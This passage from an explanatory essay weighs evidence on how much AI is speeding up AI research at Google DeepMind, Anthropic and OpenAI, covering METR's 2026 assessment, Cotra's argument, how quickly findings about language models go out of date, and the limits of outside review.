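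In an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links this help to a faster launch schedule.

Both statements can be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI, and a steady index could hide a large contribution from AI. The index can't settle this, because there is no comparable lab working without AI to measure Google DeepMind against. The interview may also reflect newer models than the October report did, but it offers a judgment rather than a measurement, and a faster launch schedule is weak evidence for that judgment. Epoch AI points out that more frequent releases can look like faster progress even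 when the underlying rate is the same. One of its methods corrects for this by drawing a line between successive records.

#### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

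The estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, but much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Results on open-ended research could differ.

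Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress to be twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much. The confidence interval includes values above and below 2, so the index alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, believes it has.

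Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. The argument has three steps:

1. *Better methods have to make up for steady computation.* A model's capabilities depend on both the methods and the amount of computation used to train it. If computation grows at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If methods used to contribute one to two times as much growth as computation, they now have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast.
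2. *Researchers also need computation for experiments.* If labor and experiments matter equally in a standard economic model, multiplying labor by four only doubles the rate of discovery. The required speed-up in labor is therefore the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra allows for uncertainty by squaring 2 to 3, which gives 4 to 9.
3. *Easy ideas run out sooner.* Faster research uses them up faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly 10.

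Anthropic employees informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra considers surprisingly close to the calculated figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR's trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them, and because squaring makes the calculation very sensitive to its starting point. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 instead of 2, methods have to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and people have to work only about three times as fast. Still, the calculation shows that a modest change in overall progress can require a much larger change in how fast people work.

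| Claim | What it measures | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: success rate doubled to 46% | Tasks that employees chose to give to agents | Old agents on the same tasks, and people without AI |
| Google DeepMind: no significant speed-up | Growth of an internal capability index | The same index if nobody had used AI |
| Kavukcuoglu: AI a major factor | One executive's judgment | Any figure for progress without AI |
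| METR: Anthropic 1.9 times as fast | Benchmark growth before and after October 2025 | Anthropic's progress over the same year without AI |

These measures are too different to show which company gets the most help from AI. Anthropic also reports that the share of its research and development work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" means completing most of a task under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%.

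### Findings that expire

The slowdown reported in 2025 may have been real for tools that programmers no longer use. Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University examined how often findings become outdated in this way. In a paper published online on November 2, 2026, they re-tested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Most of the findings no longer held or had become much weaker within 15 months of publication.

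For example, early language models often cited papers that didn't exist, but the best current models almost never do, according to *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026).

The study covered only famous findings about language models. Many of these are about embarrassing failures, which developers have good reason to fix first. They might also fix only the well-known example. A model that has learned how many r's are in "strawberry" may still miscount the letters in another word, so a finding can seem outdated while the weakness remains.

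An expired finding is different from a false one. To tell them apart, researchers have to run the test on both the original model and current ones:

| Original model | Current models | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect appears | Effect appears | The finding still holds |
| Effect appears | No effect | It was true of older models |
| No effect | No effect | It was false from the start |
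| No effect | Effect appears | It was wrong when published but is true now |

The claim that GPT-5 had solved open Erdős problems belongs in the last row. It was false when it was made in October 2025, and later models solving some of these problems doesn't make it true. Once a company retires a model, nobody outside the company can rerun the original test, and it may become impossible to tell an expired finding from a false one.

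Authors can avoid some of this confusion by naming the tested model in their conclusions. Turner describes an April 2026 paper which concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain biology questions. The paper tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and acknowledged this limitation in its discussion. The result may be sound for that model, but GPT-4o is a weak baseline for a claim about generative AI in 2026.

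Slow publication makes such cases common. Computer scientist Mark Finlayson told Axios (*AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, 2026) that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life". Turner recommends posting papers before peer review and even suggests skipping review for results that will soon be out of date. Faster publication would help readers learn about new models, but skipping review would remove one of the few chances to catch a bad comparison.

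The risk of relying on an outdated paper in a safety decision depends on what the paper found. A finding that models invent references makes current models look worse than they are if they no longer do so. The greater concern for safety is an old finding that models could not carry out a dangerous task, because relying on it now could mean missing a dangerous capability, as can happen with weak elicitation.

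### What outsiders can check

Outside reviewers can catch errors that a company has overlooked or has little reason to look for. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and its questions too poorly designed to support the conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and other later evidence.

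METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the survey. A reviewer with access to such evidence can check far more than the public can, but readers then have to trust the reviewer's judgment.

The October assessment had the same limitation on a larger scale. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, but readers can't check its reasons for attributing about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models for the work. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it also seems unlikely METR simply found what it was looking for, since its team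 had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Access to unreleased models can also change estimates of progress. Mowshowitz reports that adding data from Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only the public models, someone could still argue for a single jump rather than faster progress. METR saw benchmark results for the internal models but did not have unrestricted access to them, so it could not freely run its own tests to check the scores.

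Even with good access, reviewers can disagree with a company about what the same evidence means. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

Outside researchers can also run their own tests, which avoids redactions but limits them to models they can use. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reported, as a tentative result, that leading agents still found such research difficult.

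Because the researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, they looked for collaborators with other views and published the disagreements that remained. They would like to include committed opponents in future teams.

Testing is also getting harder as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. An outside tester can write new tasks to rule out leaked answers, recruit and pay suitable experts, and try many prompts and tools. If the model still fails, the tester knows that this amount of effort was not enough, but not what a better-funded team could get the model to do.

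A company could measure how AI affects the speed of its research by repeating METR's experiment internally. An outsider would randomly choose which projects may use AI, then compare how long the projects take and how good the results are. This would provide the comparison that all the company figures lack, but the company would have to accept slower work on half of its projects. The experiment could also underestimate how much AI speeds up the company as a whole, because projects without AI would still benefit from software and ideas that AI had already helped to produce.
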